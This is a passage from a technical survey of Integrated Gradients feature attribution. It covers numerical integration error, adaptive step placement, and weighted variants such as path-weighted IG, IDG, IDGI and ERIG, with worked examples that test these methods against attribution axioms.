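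Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradients at different positions tend to be correlated, so such terms do not fully average out along the path. If a pixel's unwanted gradient were independent from step to step, averaging over 100 steps would shrink it to about a tenth of its typical size. With correlated gradients, part of the unwanted signal remains however many steps are used, because that part belongs to the integral itself. Kapishnikov and colleagues' remedy, Guided IG, changes the path to avoid large gradients.

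*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* traces the irregular gradients to training, which optimizes for correct outputs but usually does not constrain gradients with respect to the input. In deep networks, these gradients can resemble white noise. The paper estimates the noise in attribution maps with two techniques from image processing. On all six ImageNet classifiers in its main comparison, IG had the highest noise of the six methods tested. This ranking needs some care because both estimates are variances. A method whose attributions are all smaller will score as less noisy unless the maps are first put on the same scale.

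### Missing a steep rise

A computer evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points, so its estimate of the integral can also be wrong. Suppose a feature increases by 1 along the path, and a function of that feature rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first 5% of the path and is flat afterwards. The gradient is 20 on the rise and 0 elsewhere, so the correct attribution is 20 × 0.05 = 1. Dividing the path into ten equal steps and evaluating the gradient at the end of each one (0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) gives 0 every time, so the estimated attribution is 0.

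| Rule | Readings on the rise | Estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal steps, right ends | None | 0 |
| Ten equal steps, left ends | α = 0 | 2 |
| Ten equal steps, midpoints | α = 0.05, exactly at the kink | 0 or 2, depending on the software |
| Ten equal steps, average of left and right sums | α = 0, at half weight | 1 |
| Ten Gauss–Legendre points | α ≈ 0.013 | 0.67 |
| Five steps of 0.01, then five of 0.19, midpoints | Five | 1 |

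The average of the left and right sums, known as the trapezoidal rule, happens to be exact here. If the rise took up the first 2% of the path, the gradient there would be 50 and the rule would give 2.5. The true value lies between the left and right sums, as it must whenever the gradient only falls, or only rises, along the path. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses this fact to bound the error for a one-layer network with softplus units, a rounded version of ReLU, and shows that rounder units require fewer steps.

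Gauss–Legendre quadrature evaluates a function at m unevenly spaced points and weights the values so that their sum is the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Feng and colleagues designed a graph classifier around this property, using only linear operations and L rounds of squaring. Its gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ − 1, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ evaluations give the exact integral (four for three rounds). This exactness is not guaranteed for an ordinary ReLU network, because its gradient jumps.

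### How many steps are enough

In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps between pieces but is constant within each one, and the path crosses a finite number of pieces. The integral can therefore be computed exactly by multiplying each piece's gradient by the piece's length and adding the results. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, did this for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The average number of pieces per path ranged from 2,583 to 14,065 across the networks.

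They then compared the exact attributions with ordinary estimates, choosing the number of steps by the usual test that the attributions add up to roughly the change in output. The estimates were off by 25%, 24% and 45% on average. They still passed the test because errors in different pixels can cancel. If one attribution is too high by 1 and another too low by 1, the sum is still right. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, show more generally that the gap in the sum is only a lower bound on the total error, so a small gap is necessary but not sufficient for accurate attributions. A more demanding test is to double the number of steps and see whether the attribution map changes.

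Sotoudeh and Thakur also counted how many readings each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact attributions and stay there.

| Network | Left ends | Right ends | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 gradient evaluations, so they somewhat understate the number needed. With the same steps, all three rules use the same gradients between the ends of the path and differ only in how they weight the gradients at the two ends. The trapezoidal rule is therefore an improvement that takes little extra computation, although it did worse than the others for some images in every network.

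Larger networks can need more gradient readings along the path. For Inception-v3 on about 40,000 ImageNet images, Swain and Singhi found that the average gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output was 71% with 16 readings, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128. Even 128 readings did not quite meet the usual target of 5%, and the pixel-level error may have been larger. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) gives 200 to 1,000 steps as the typical range.

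*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on language models. The gap showed no noticeable reduction beyond about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model converged more slowly and was run with 1,000. EAP-IG, which scores edges instead of words, uses only a few steps. The number of steps needed varies by network, so the original advice of 20 to 300 is best treated as a starting point.

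### Placing the readings where the gradient changes

Since the gradient changes most on a short stretch, it makes sense to put more readings there. Swain and Singhi choose the positions once per network. When each gradient stands for the step that follows it, the error is at most roughly

½ Σₖ |h′(αₖ)| × (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)²,

where h is the quantity being integrated for one feature and h′ its rate of change along the path. They estimated the average size of h′ from 200 images and picked the positions that minimise this bound. For IG it peaked near α = 0.1, about where the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. With 16 readings, the gap fell from 71% to 40%. With 128 the improvement all but vanished, from 6.6% to 6.5%.

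Bhat and Raychowdhury adapt the positions of the steps to each image. They divide the path into a few equal intervals, measure how much the predicted probability changes over each, and distribute the steps in proportion to the square root of that change. They use the square root because strict proportion would leave almost no steps in intervals where the probability barely changes. On Inception-v3, the method reached the same gap as equally spaced steps with 2.7 to 3.6 times fewer steps, and finding the positions took at most 3.2% of the running time.

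Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), however, report in *Integrated Decision Gradients* that a similar scheme made only a minor difference to ordinary IG. The disagreement may be partly due to how success was measured. Moving gradient samples to where the model's output rises leaves fewer for the flat stretch, where individual pixels can still have large gradients. Errors there tend to cancel when the attributions are summed, so the gap that Bhat and Raychowdhury measured could shrink even if the attribution map did not improve as much.

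### Unequal sampling and unequal weights

Gradients sampled at uneven positions estimate the same quantity as evenly spaced ones only if each is multiplied by the length of path it represents. In the last row of the table of rules, five gradients of 20 come from the first 5% of the path and five gradients of 0 come from the rest. Multiplying them by their step lengths, 0.01 and 0.19 respectively, and adding the results gives the correct attribution of 1. Averaging them equally gives (5 × 20 + 5 × 0)/10 = 10.

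A plain average of the readings weights the path unevenly, as the slow-starting path did for min(x, 1). Here the weight is 10 on the first 5% of the path and about 0.53 on the rest, and adding readings in the same proportions does not correct it. In general, if p(α) is the density of the readings, scaled to average 1, a plain average estimates the integral of p(α) times the gradient. Dividing each reading by p(α) before averaging recovers IG.

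For min(x, 1) between 0 and 2, Walker and colleagues mistakenly state that IG gives x an attribution of 2, although the output rises by only 1. The mistake is easy to make, because averaging the gradients from only the rising half of the path and multiplying by the whole distance gives 2.

Their own method contains both kinds of adjustment. It samples the gradient at more points where the logit changes quickly, and divides by the local number of samples to compensate. It also multiplies each gradient by the logit's rate of change, without compensating. The extra sampling affects only how accurately a given number of samples estimates the integral, but the multiplication defines a new attribution, which would differ from IG even if the integral were computed exactly.

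## Weights set by position on the path

The simplest extra factor depends only on how far along the path the gradient lies. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, put a continuous, non-negative path weight g(α) inside the IG integral:

PWIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ g(α) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The user has to choose g. Kamalov and colleagues suggest a weight that grows towards the input for studying the last stages of a prediction, and one that is larger near the baseline for studying how the prediction starts to form. A weight that is smaller in the middle of the path would reduce the influence of blended inputs that look unrealistic and produce erratic gradients.

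They tried only one weight, g(α) = e^α. It is fairly mild, rising from 1 at the baseline to 2.72 at the input, so the second half of the path gets 62% of the total weight. The network sorted MRI brain scans from the public OASIS-1 collection into four grades, from no dementia to moderate dementia, with 99.8% accuracy on the validation set. With 50 steps per scan, the method highlighted cortical and subcortical regions consistent with clinical markers of dementia, and the maps for healthy brains were more diffuse.

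These results are one figure of example scans, with no scores and no IG maps for comparison, so they don't show what the weight contributed. Kamalov and colleagues also clipped the attributions at the 60th and 95th percentiles. Clipping at the 60th sets the weakest 60% of values to the same level, which would make an unweighted map look cleaner too.

### The completeness error

Let F′(α) be the rate at which the output changes along the path. By the chain rule, the weighted attributions of all the features sum to the integral of g(α) × F′(α), whereas completeness requires the integral of F′(α) alone. The difference is the completeness error:

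R = ∫₀¹ (1 − g(α)) × F′(α) dα.

A stretch of the path contributes to R only if the output changes there and the weight g differs from 1. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, so R can be zero even when some stretches contribute. For example, if the output rises at a steady rate, any weight that averages 1 gives R = 0. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, a later paper by Kamalov and others, states that R is zero only if g equals 1 throughout or the output changes only where g equals 1. This is too strict for a single function because it leaves out cancellation.

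Saturation can make the error large. Suppose the output rises steadily until α = 0.28, the average position at which Inception-v3's output had completed 90% of its rise, and then stays flat. The weight 2α averages 1 over the whole path but only 0.28 over the rise, so the attributions sum to 28% of the change in output. With the reversed weight, 2(1 − α), they sum to 172%.

The weight can also change the ranking of the features. For F = x₁ + x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradients along the straight line are 1 and 2α, and the output rises by 2.

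| Weight g(α) | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IG) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| α | ½ | ⅔ | 7/6 |
| 2α | 1 | 4/3 | 7/3 |
| 2(1 − α) | 1 | ⅔ | 5/3 |
| e^α | 1.72 | 2 | 3.72 |

For g(α) = α, the error is the integral of (1 − α)(1 + 2α), which is 5/6, the gap between 7/6 and 2. IG gives the two features equal credit. Weights that favour the input end give x₂ more credit than x₁, because x₂'s gradient is largest there, and the reversed weight gives x₁ more.

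The two features should get equal credit for the change in output, because they do not interact and each raises the output by exactly 1 whatever the other does. Ranking x₂ first instead reflects which feature would change the output more if it moved slightly from its present value.

### Game theory without completeness

*Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) works out what remains of Aumann and Shapley's theory without completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. It keeps linearity, symmetry, monotonicity and projection as axioms. Monotonicity requires that no player get a negative value if adding players never reduces what a coalition earns. Projection requires that players whose contributions add up each get their own contribution.

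They considered a broad class of games with a continuum of players, each individually negligible. The methods that satisfy the four axioms there are exactly Aumann and Shapley's integral multiplied by a bounded, non-negative weight that averages 1. These weighted integrals are the counterpart of path-weighted IG, but the theorem is about games and does not automatically apply to networks. In the example, x₁ simply adds 1 to the output, but the weights α and e^α give it attributions of ½ and 1.72, so both violate projection. Dividing each weight by its average would fix this.

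Dubey and colleagues dropped efficiency because they wanted to describe a player's prospects in a game. They accepted that efficiency is a natural requirement for fair division, which is closer to what IG does.

The case for efficiency is weaker if the user needs only a ranking. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding family for a finite number of players. A player's value is their average contribution to a random coalition that each other player joins with probability t, averaged over some distribution of t between 0 and 1. Efficiency requires a uniform distribution, which gives the Shapley value. Putting all the weight on a single t gives a weighted Banzhaf value, which is analogous to computing an attribution from the gradient at one point on the path.

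Efficiency does more than set the scale. In the example above, the weight 2α has the right scale for linear functions but still changes the ranking. According to Li and colleagues, many researchers nonetheless regard efficiency as a redundant normalising step when only the ranking matters, and experiments have found that non-uniform distributions often do better in practical tasks.

### Drawing baselines from the path

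*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* averages ordinary IG over many randomly drawn baselines. Each baseline is a point on the path, b = x′ + s(x − x′), where the position s is drawn between 0 and 1 with density p. The paper proves that this average equals path-weighted IG with a particular weight.

1. The line from b to x is the part of the original path from α = s onwards. Since the speed of movement does not matter, IG from this baseline gives feature i the attribution (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ₛ¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα.
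2. The gradient at position α therefore counts in full if s ≤ α, and not at all if s > α.
3. On average over the draws, it counts with the probability that s ≤ α. This probability is the cumulative distribution G(α), so the averaged attribution is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα.

If every position is equally likely, G(α) = α, which is the second weight in the table. If half the draws use the original baseline and half use the midpoint, the weight is ½ on the first half of the path and 1 on the second. Conversely, any weight that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling corresponds to some way of drawing baselines. The weight e^α also fits after division by e, if 37% of the draws use the original baseline.

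Drawing baselines is therefore different from drawing the gradient positions themselves, which weights the path by p instead of G.

The equivalence saves computation because one weighted sum along the original path replaces many separate IG calculations. For smooth functions, the error of that sum shrinks as 1/m, where m is the number of gradients. Averaging over m random baselines reduces the error only as 1/√m, and each baseline requires its own integral.

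The averaged attributions satisfy a modified form of completeness. They sum to F(x) minus the average output over the drawn baselines, because IG from each baseline b sums to F(x) − F(b). For F = x₁ + x₂² and uniform draws, the average output is ½ + ⅓ = 5/6, so the attributions sum to 2 − 5/6 = 7/6, as in the table.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* presents this average as a steadier reference than the output at a single baseline. In a network that saturates early, however, many of the drawn baselines are already on the plateau, so the method mostly compares the input with baselines that give about the same output. For min(x, 1) from 0 to 2, half of the baselines have an output of 1, the average output is ¾, and x receives an attribution of only ¼.

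### Does the weight α reduce noise?

The paper also claims that uniform draws cut the variance of the attributions to a third. It models each gradient along the path as a signal plus white noise, meaning noise that has the same strength σ² everywhere and is unrelated from one position to the next. The variance of a weighted attribution is then

σ² × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × ∫₀¹ g(α)² dα.

The integral is 1 for IG and ⅓ for g(α) = α. The paper checked this by adding random noise to the gradients of a linear, a quadratic and a sigmoidal function in 1,000 trials. The variance fell from about 0.0099 to 0.0033 in all three cases. This confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about real networks, because the added noise followed the model's assumptions.

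The paper reports the variances without the average attributions, which also shrink. If the signal is constant along the path, the weight α halves it. Multiplying every IG attribution by ½ would also halve the signal and would cut the variance to a quarter, lower than the third that α gives. Neither change makes the signal easier to tell from the noise.

A fair comparison uses weights that average 1 and so leave a constant signal unchanged. Rescaling α in this way gives 2α, and the integral of (2α)² is 4/3. For the same signal, the variance is therefore a third higher than with IG. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends the result to every weight that averages 1:

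1 = (∫₀¹ g(α) × 1 dα)² ≤ ∫₀¹ g(α)² dα × ∫₀¹ 1² dα = ∫₀¹ g(α)² dα.

The two sides are equal only if g is constant, so the uniform weight of IG has the lowest variance. The rescaled version of e^α has 1.08 times the variance of IG. Both results are derived mathematically from the paper's own noise model with a constant signal, not measured in an experiment.

If the signal or the noise varies along the path, then by the same inequality the best weight at each position is instead proportional to the signal divided by the noise variance. Weighting the input end more heavily would then help if gradients there had more signal or less noise.

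Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue similarly against the equal weights in the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contributions over coalitions of every size. For linear models with correlated features, they calculated exactly which of two features, known alone, would better recover the prediction. The Shapley value ranked the wrong feature first for some inputs, more often when the correlation was stronger. They instead learn the weights from data. On several real datasets, the features ranked highest by the learned weights recovered the model's predictions better than those ranked highest by the Shapley value.

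*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes noisier gradient spikes both on the flat stretch at the start of the path and on the plateau at the end. If that pattern is general, the best weight for images would peak somewhere in between rather than rise all the way to the input. Kapishnikov and colleagues also found that gradients at different positions tend to be correlated, which casts doubt on the assumption of white noise.

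### Keeping the start or the end

Miglani and colleagues propose Left-IG, which emphasises the earlier part of the path, unlike the weights e^α and α, which increase along it. Its weight is 1 up to the cut-off α*, where the output has completed 90% of its rise, and 0 afterwards. Since α* depends on the output, the weight is not set by position alone.

Left-IG avoids the plateau, where the output hardly changes, while weighting towards the input end reduces the influence of images that barely resemble the input. The choice makes a large difference in the earlier saturation example, F = min(5x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃, where x₁ alone produces the rise.

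| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Left-IG | 0.9 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| Weight 2α | 0.2 | 3 | −3 |

Left-IG ranks x₁ first, while the weight 2α makes it even less prominent than IG does.

Miglani and colleagues tested the two ends of the path on the same three image classifiers where they had measured saturation. They ranked the pixels by attribution, then removed them in steps of 10%, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. A larger area between the two output curves means the ranking separates important pixels from unimportant ones more clearly. They also measured how much the attributions changed, relative to their size, under small random changes to the image.

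| | Left-IG | IG | Only the part after α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area between curves, Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| Area between curves, ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| Area between curves, VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |
| Relative change, Inception-v3 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Relative change, ResNet-50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Relative change, VGG-19 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Left-IG did best on both measures in every network, and keeping only the part of the path after α* did worst. Keeping only that part is the same as using the blend at α* as the baseline, so it is an extreme case of drawing baselines from the path. The results are therefore evidence against favouring the input end, although the comparison did not include a gradual weight such as α. The removal test replaced pixels with zeros, which were also the baseline, so it may favour some methods over others.

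Left-IG attributions always sum to 90% of the change in output, so dividing them by 0.9 restores completeness exactly. The earlier result that completeness forces g to equal 1 does not apply here, because it concerns a weight fixed in advance. Left-IG is not linear, because its cut-off depends on the function. For x₁ and x₂² separately, it gives attributions of 0.9 each. For their sum, the cut-off falls at α = 0.93, and the attributions are 0.93 and 0.87.

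### Weights over baselines

A different use of weights is to combine the IG attributions from several baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which draws baselines from the data and averages the results:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))],

where E is the average over random baselines x′ and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The method thus gives every position on each path the same weight. Path-sampled IG is the special case in which all the baselines lie on one line through the input. With baselines from real data, a black pixel can receive credit, since most of the baselines have some other colour there.

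The attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues show that implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance carry over directly from IG. Completeness and symmetry need new versions that refer to the whole distribution of baselines, and non-decreasing positivity has no direct equivalent.

Erion and colleagues designed the method for training, where they penalised a network for attributions that looked wrong, such as very different values for neighbouring pixels. Computing a full integral for every example at every training step would be too slow, but a single random pair of baseline and position was enough because the errors average out over many steps. According to *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), one position per baseline works well because the feature's rate of movement along a straight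 line is known exactly, so only the gradient has to be sampled.

On synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 benchmark scores. Most margins were small, for example 3.73 against 3.67. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, but their test treats the 18 scores as independent, and many are variations on one measure.

In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that some baselines should get more weight than others. For each baseline, they compute an IG map and count how many of its top-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the network's score. The weight is inversely proportional to this count, so a baseline with a count of 1,000 gets twice the weight of one with a count of 2,000. The weights sum to 1, which preserves completeness relative to the weighted average of the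 network's outputs at the baselines. Linearity no longer holds in general, because the weights depend on the network.

The six baselines were black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two random images. Across seven networks, the weighting improved the score on a deletion test by 19% to 36% over equal weights. This test measures how quickly the output falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. The overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the annotated object rose by 6% to 19%. Dropping the baselines with very low weights gave almost the same results.

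Part of the improvement on the deletion test comes from the method itself, which gives more weight to baselines whose maps already do well when top-ranked pixels are masked. Overlap is a more independent check, and it shows smaller gains. The comparison also doesn't show whether weighting improves on expected gradients as Erion and colleagues defined it, because the equally weighted version used the same six artificial baselines instead of real images. Weighting is also slower, at 3.45 seconds per image compared with 0.60.

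## Weights set by the change in output

Left-IG uses the output to decide where to cut the path, but gives every gradient before the cut-off full weight. Three later methods weight gradients along the whole path by the change in output, so a gradient counts for a lot where the output is changing quickly and for little on a plateau. Integrated decision gradients (IDG) keeps the IG formula and adds the output's rate of change as an extra factor. IDGI and ERIG depart further from IG. They leave out the feature's own movement and divide the change in output over each step among the features according to the size of their gradients.

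### Integrated decision gradients

Walker and colleagues argue that if the output doesn't change over a step, the gradients in that step cannot have mattered to the decision. They therefore propose a new axiom: a method must add to the attributions wherever the output's rate of change along the path is nonzero, and nowhere else. IG violates this axiom because features with large opposite gradients still receive attribution where the output is constant.

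IDG satisfies it by multiplying each gradient by F′(α), the rate at which the output changes at position α:

IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × F′(α) dα.

The extra factor takes almost no computation, because it follows from gradients that IG already computes. Walker and colleagues state that IDG is the only path method that satisfies their axiom, but weighting by the square of F′(α) would also satisfy it. Making the weight proportional to the rate of change is therefore a choice, and they introduce it as a conjecture.

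In the saturation example, F = min(5x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃, the output rises at a rate of 5 until α = 0.2 and is constant afterwards. IDG gives the three features 5, 3 and −3, where IG gave 1, 3 and −3, so x₁, which produced the rise, now ranks first. IDG's attributions are proportional to IG's attributions from the rising stretch alone, which were 1, 0.6 and −0.6.

The IDG attributions sum to 5, although the output rose by only 1. Setting g(α) = F′(α) in the completeness error from *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* shows why. The attributions sum to

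∫₀¹ F′(α)² dα = (F(x) − F(x′))² + the variance of F′ along the path.

The sum of the IDG attributions therefore grows with how steeply the logit rises, as well as how far. For one of Walker and colleagues' photographs, the logit rose from 0 to 7.2 over the first fifth of the path. The exact IDG attributions for that image must sum to at least 7.2²/0.2, or about 259, regardless of how the logit varied within that fifth.

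Squaring also means that doubling the output quadruples the attributions, and that a fall in output counts the same as a rise. The total attribution is therefore never negative. For example, if F = −x and x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, but IDG gives x an attribution of +1.

Dividing all the attributions for an image by one constant can correct their total without changing their ranking, but it can't correct their proportions. For F = x₁ + x₂² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each feature raises the output by 1, but IDG attributes 2 to x₁ and 7/3 to x₂.

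Walker and colleagues nevertheless claim completeness for IDG when the output never falls along the path. Their proof integrates over the output itself, β, instead of the position α. Since F′(α) dα = dβ, IDG becomes the feature's total movement multiplied by the integral of its gradient over the levels of the output. IDG therefore gives equal weight to equal steps in the output, whereas IG gives equal weight to equal steps along the path. But this doesn't make IDG a path method, which would multiply each gradient by the feature's movement per unit of output. That movement is small where the output rises fast, but the proof keeps the multiplier fixed. The function x² is a counterexample. It rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, without ever falling, but IDG gives x an attribution of 4/3 instead of 1.

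### Sampling where the output rises

Because IDG puts most of its weight where the output rises steeply, Walker and colleagues place more gradient readings there:

1. Divide the path into N equal intervals and compute the output at their ends.
2. Allocate M gradient readings to the intervals in proportion to how much the output rises over each, rounded to whole numbers.
3. Space the readings evenly within each interval. Multiply each gradient by the output's rate of change and by the length of path that the reading represents.
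4. Add up the results for each feature and multiply by its total movement.

They set both N and M to 50, so an image needs about 50 extra forward passes on top of the 50 gradients. In the photograph with the steep logit, 31 of the 50 readings fell in the first fifth of the path. In another example, 50 adaptive readings produced a map about as good as one from 600 evenly spaced readings. However, an interval where the output falls while the total change is positive gets a negative allocation and so no readings, even though the formula and the axiom behind it require such intervals to count.

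On 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks, IDG beat IG, Left-IG and two methods with curved paths on all twelve scores, and Walker and colleagues called it the state of the art in 2023. They also used ResNet-101 to separate the effect of the weight from that of the sampling. An insertion test restores the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image, so a higher score is better, while a lower score is better in the deletion test.

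| | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG, adaptive steps | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG, even steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG, adaptive steps | 0.586 | 0.110 |

The weight helps with both even and adaptive sampling. But on the deletion test, adaptive sampling alone closed about two-thirds of the gap between IG and evenly sampled IDG, which is more than the minor effect Walker and colleagues describe. In a comparison published since 2023 that included IDG, Murphy and Shrestha found that their own Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure.

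### Splitting each step in two

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, look for the noise inside each step instead of on particular stretches of the path. Their method, whose full name is Important Direction Gradient Integration, works with any path that a computer follows in small steps. At each step it takes the gradient g at the starting point and the change in output d from the start of the step to its end. Feature i then receives

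d × gᵢ² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²).

A feature's attribution is the sum of these amounts over all the steps.

The formula comes from splitting each step into two parts. One part lies along the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. The other is at right angles to the gradient, so to a first approximation it leaves the output unchanged. Yang and colleagues call these the important direction and the noise direction. IG multiplies the gradient by the whole step, while IDGI uses only the part along the gradient.

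For F = x₁ + 2x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 2) everywhere and the output rises by 3. Because the function is linear, the result is the same for any number of steps.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along the gradient | 0.6 | 1.2 | |
| Movement at right angles to it | 0.4 | −0.2 | |
| Gradient × movement along it (IDGI) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Gradient × movement at right angles (discarded) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
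| Gradient × whole movement (IG) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Yang and colleagues justify discarding the second part by splitting each step into two legs. The first leg follows the gradient until the output reaches its value at the end of the step. The second leg returns to the path through points that all have that same output. The output changes only on the first leg, so any attribution from the second must be noise.

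This argument fails in the example because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds exactly 1 to the output whatever the value of x₂, and raising x₂ adds 2. The discarded amounts of 0.4 and −0.4 cancel in the sum, but they are part of the features' true contributions. Discarding them moves some of x₁'s credit to x₂ only because the function is steeper in x₂.

The effect is clearer with the input (1, 0). The output rises by 1, entirely because of x₁, and IG gives the features 1 and 0. IDGI gives 0.2 to x₁ and 0.8 to x₂, even though x₂ did not change. The first part of IDGI's hypothetical path ends at (0.2, 0.4), where the output is also 1, so the attributions describe the change to that point rather than to the actual input.

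IDGI can credit features that have not changed from the baseline. One attraction of this is that a black pixel can receive credit even with a black baseline, which is impossible in IG. But the credit depends on how strongly the output would respond if the pixel changed, not on what its blackness contributed.

The direction of the gradient also depends on the units of the features. Measuring x₂ in units half as large turns the same function into x₁ + y₂, with y₂ going from 0 to 2. The gradient is now (1, 1), and IDGI splits the rise of 3 into 1.5 and 1.5 instead of 0.6 and 2.4. IG gives 1 and 2 in either case. This dependence on units matters less for image pixels, which share a scale, than for a table that mixes ages with incomes.

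### What IDGI keeps and what it costs

Yang and colleagues claim that IDGI satisfies all of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms except linearity, some of them only if the underlying path method does too. One of these axioms is sensitivity (a), which Sarpong and Commey state as requiring that if exactly one feature differs from the baseline and the output differs as well, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. IDGI guarantees this only if the output always rises or always falls along the path, since otherwise the amounts from different steps could cancel. The example with input (1, 0) satisfies this axiom because x₁ gets 0.2, and the axiom doesn't limit the attribution of the unchanged feature.

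They argue that losing linearity matters little because people usually want to explain complex networks, not weighted sums of networks. But linearity fails even for simple functions. IDGI gives the correct attributions of 1 and 2 for x₁ and 2x₂ separately, but 0.6 and 2.4 for their sum.

Completeness holds exactly for any number of steps, provided the gradient is never zero in every feature at once, because each step distributes its own change in output and these changes add up to the total. Completeness therefore can't be used, as it usually is, to check whether there are enough steps. For F = x₁ + x₂² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IDGI with a single step uses the gradient (1, 0) at the baseline and gives x₁ the whole rise of 2. With very many steps, the attributions approach 0.96 and 1.04, which also sum to 2.

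*Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) shows that the end of the imagined first leg is only a first-order estimate, which improves as the change in output per step shrinks. Singhi and Kumari predicted that IDGI would be more sensitive than IG to the number of steps, and confirmed this on Inception-v3. Going from 8 steps to 128 raised IG's insertion score by 0.024 and IDGI's by 0.224. IDGI already scored higher at 8 steps, with about 0.20 against IG's 0.11.

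In Yang and colleagues' original tests, IDGI improved the path methods IG, Guided IG and Blur IG (whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one) on every measure for all eleven ImageNet classifiers. Singhi and Kumari repeated most of the tests on ten of the networks and mostly found the same, with small exceptions such as a slightly lower insertion score for Blur IG on three networks. The size of the improvement is less certain. On Inception-v3, plain IG scored only 0.135 in their tests, against 0.348 in the original, while the scores with IDGI were much closer, at 0.419 and 0.478 respectively.

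### A softer division by maximum entropy

IDGI lets a few very large gradients take most of the credit, because squaring exaggerates the differences between features. ERIG, the method introduced in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divides each step's change in output more evenly. Feature i's share of the change is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / (exp(g₁²/τ) + … + exp(gₙ²/τ)),

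which is a softmax of the squared gradients divided by a temperature τ. At a very low temperature, the feature with the largest gradient takes everything. At a very high one, all features get equal shares.

The shares maximise the entropy −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, which makes them as even as the constraints allow. They must be non-negative, sum to 1, and favour sensitive features enough that the weighted average Σ wᵢgᵢ² reaches some threshold γ. The squared gradient measures sensitivity because a small random change to a feature produces a variance in the output proportional to gᵢ².

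To solve the problem, attach a multiplier μ to the condition that the shares sum to 1 and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the threshold. At the best solution, the derivative with respect to each share is zero:

−ln wᵢ − 1 + μ + λgᵢ² = 0.

Each share is therefore proportional to exp(λgᵢ²), and dividing by the total gives the softmax with τ = 1/λ. If equal shares already reach the threshold, λ is 0 and the shares stay equal.

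The user fixes τ, not γ, so the derivation justifies the form of the shares but not the temperature, and a constant τ implies a different threshold at every step. The paper uses τ = 3, chosen by experiment. It also reports a test of lowering the temperature steadily from baseline to input, on the premise that gradients near the baseline are less informative. This made the deletion scores worse on all six networks tested, because the shares were most concentrated on the plateau, where concentrating them amplifies noise.

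The derivation also starts from a neutral even split, so a feature must stand out to get more than an equal share, but it gets some share even if it has no effect on the output. Suppose F = x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The gradients are 1 and 0, and with τ = 3 the exponentials are e^(1/3) ≈ 1.40 and e⁰ = 1. The irrelevant feature x₂ gets 1/2.40, or about 42% of the rise. With 99 irrelevant features, x₁ gets about 1.4% and the irrelevant features together get about 98.6%.

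ERIG therefore violates the dummy axiom, and the size of the violation depends on the units of the output. If F = 10x₁, the squared gradient is 100, and the share of x₂ falls to almost zero. Rescaling the output does not change the shares in IDGI.

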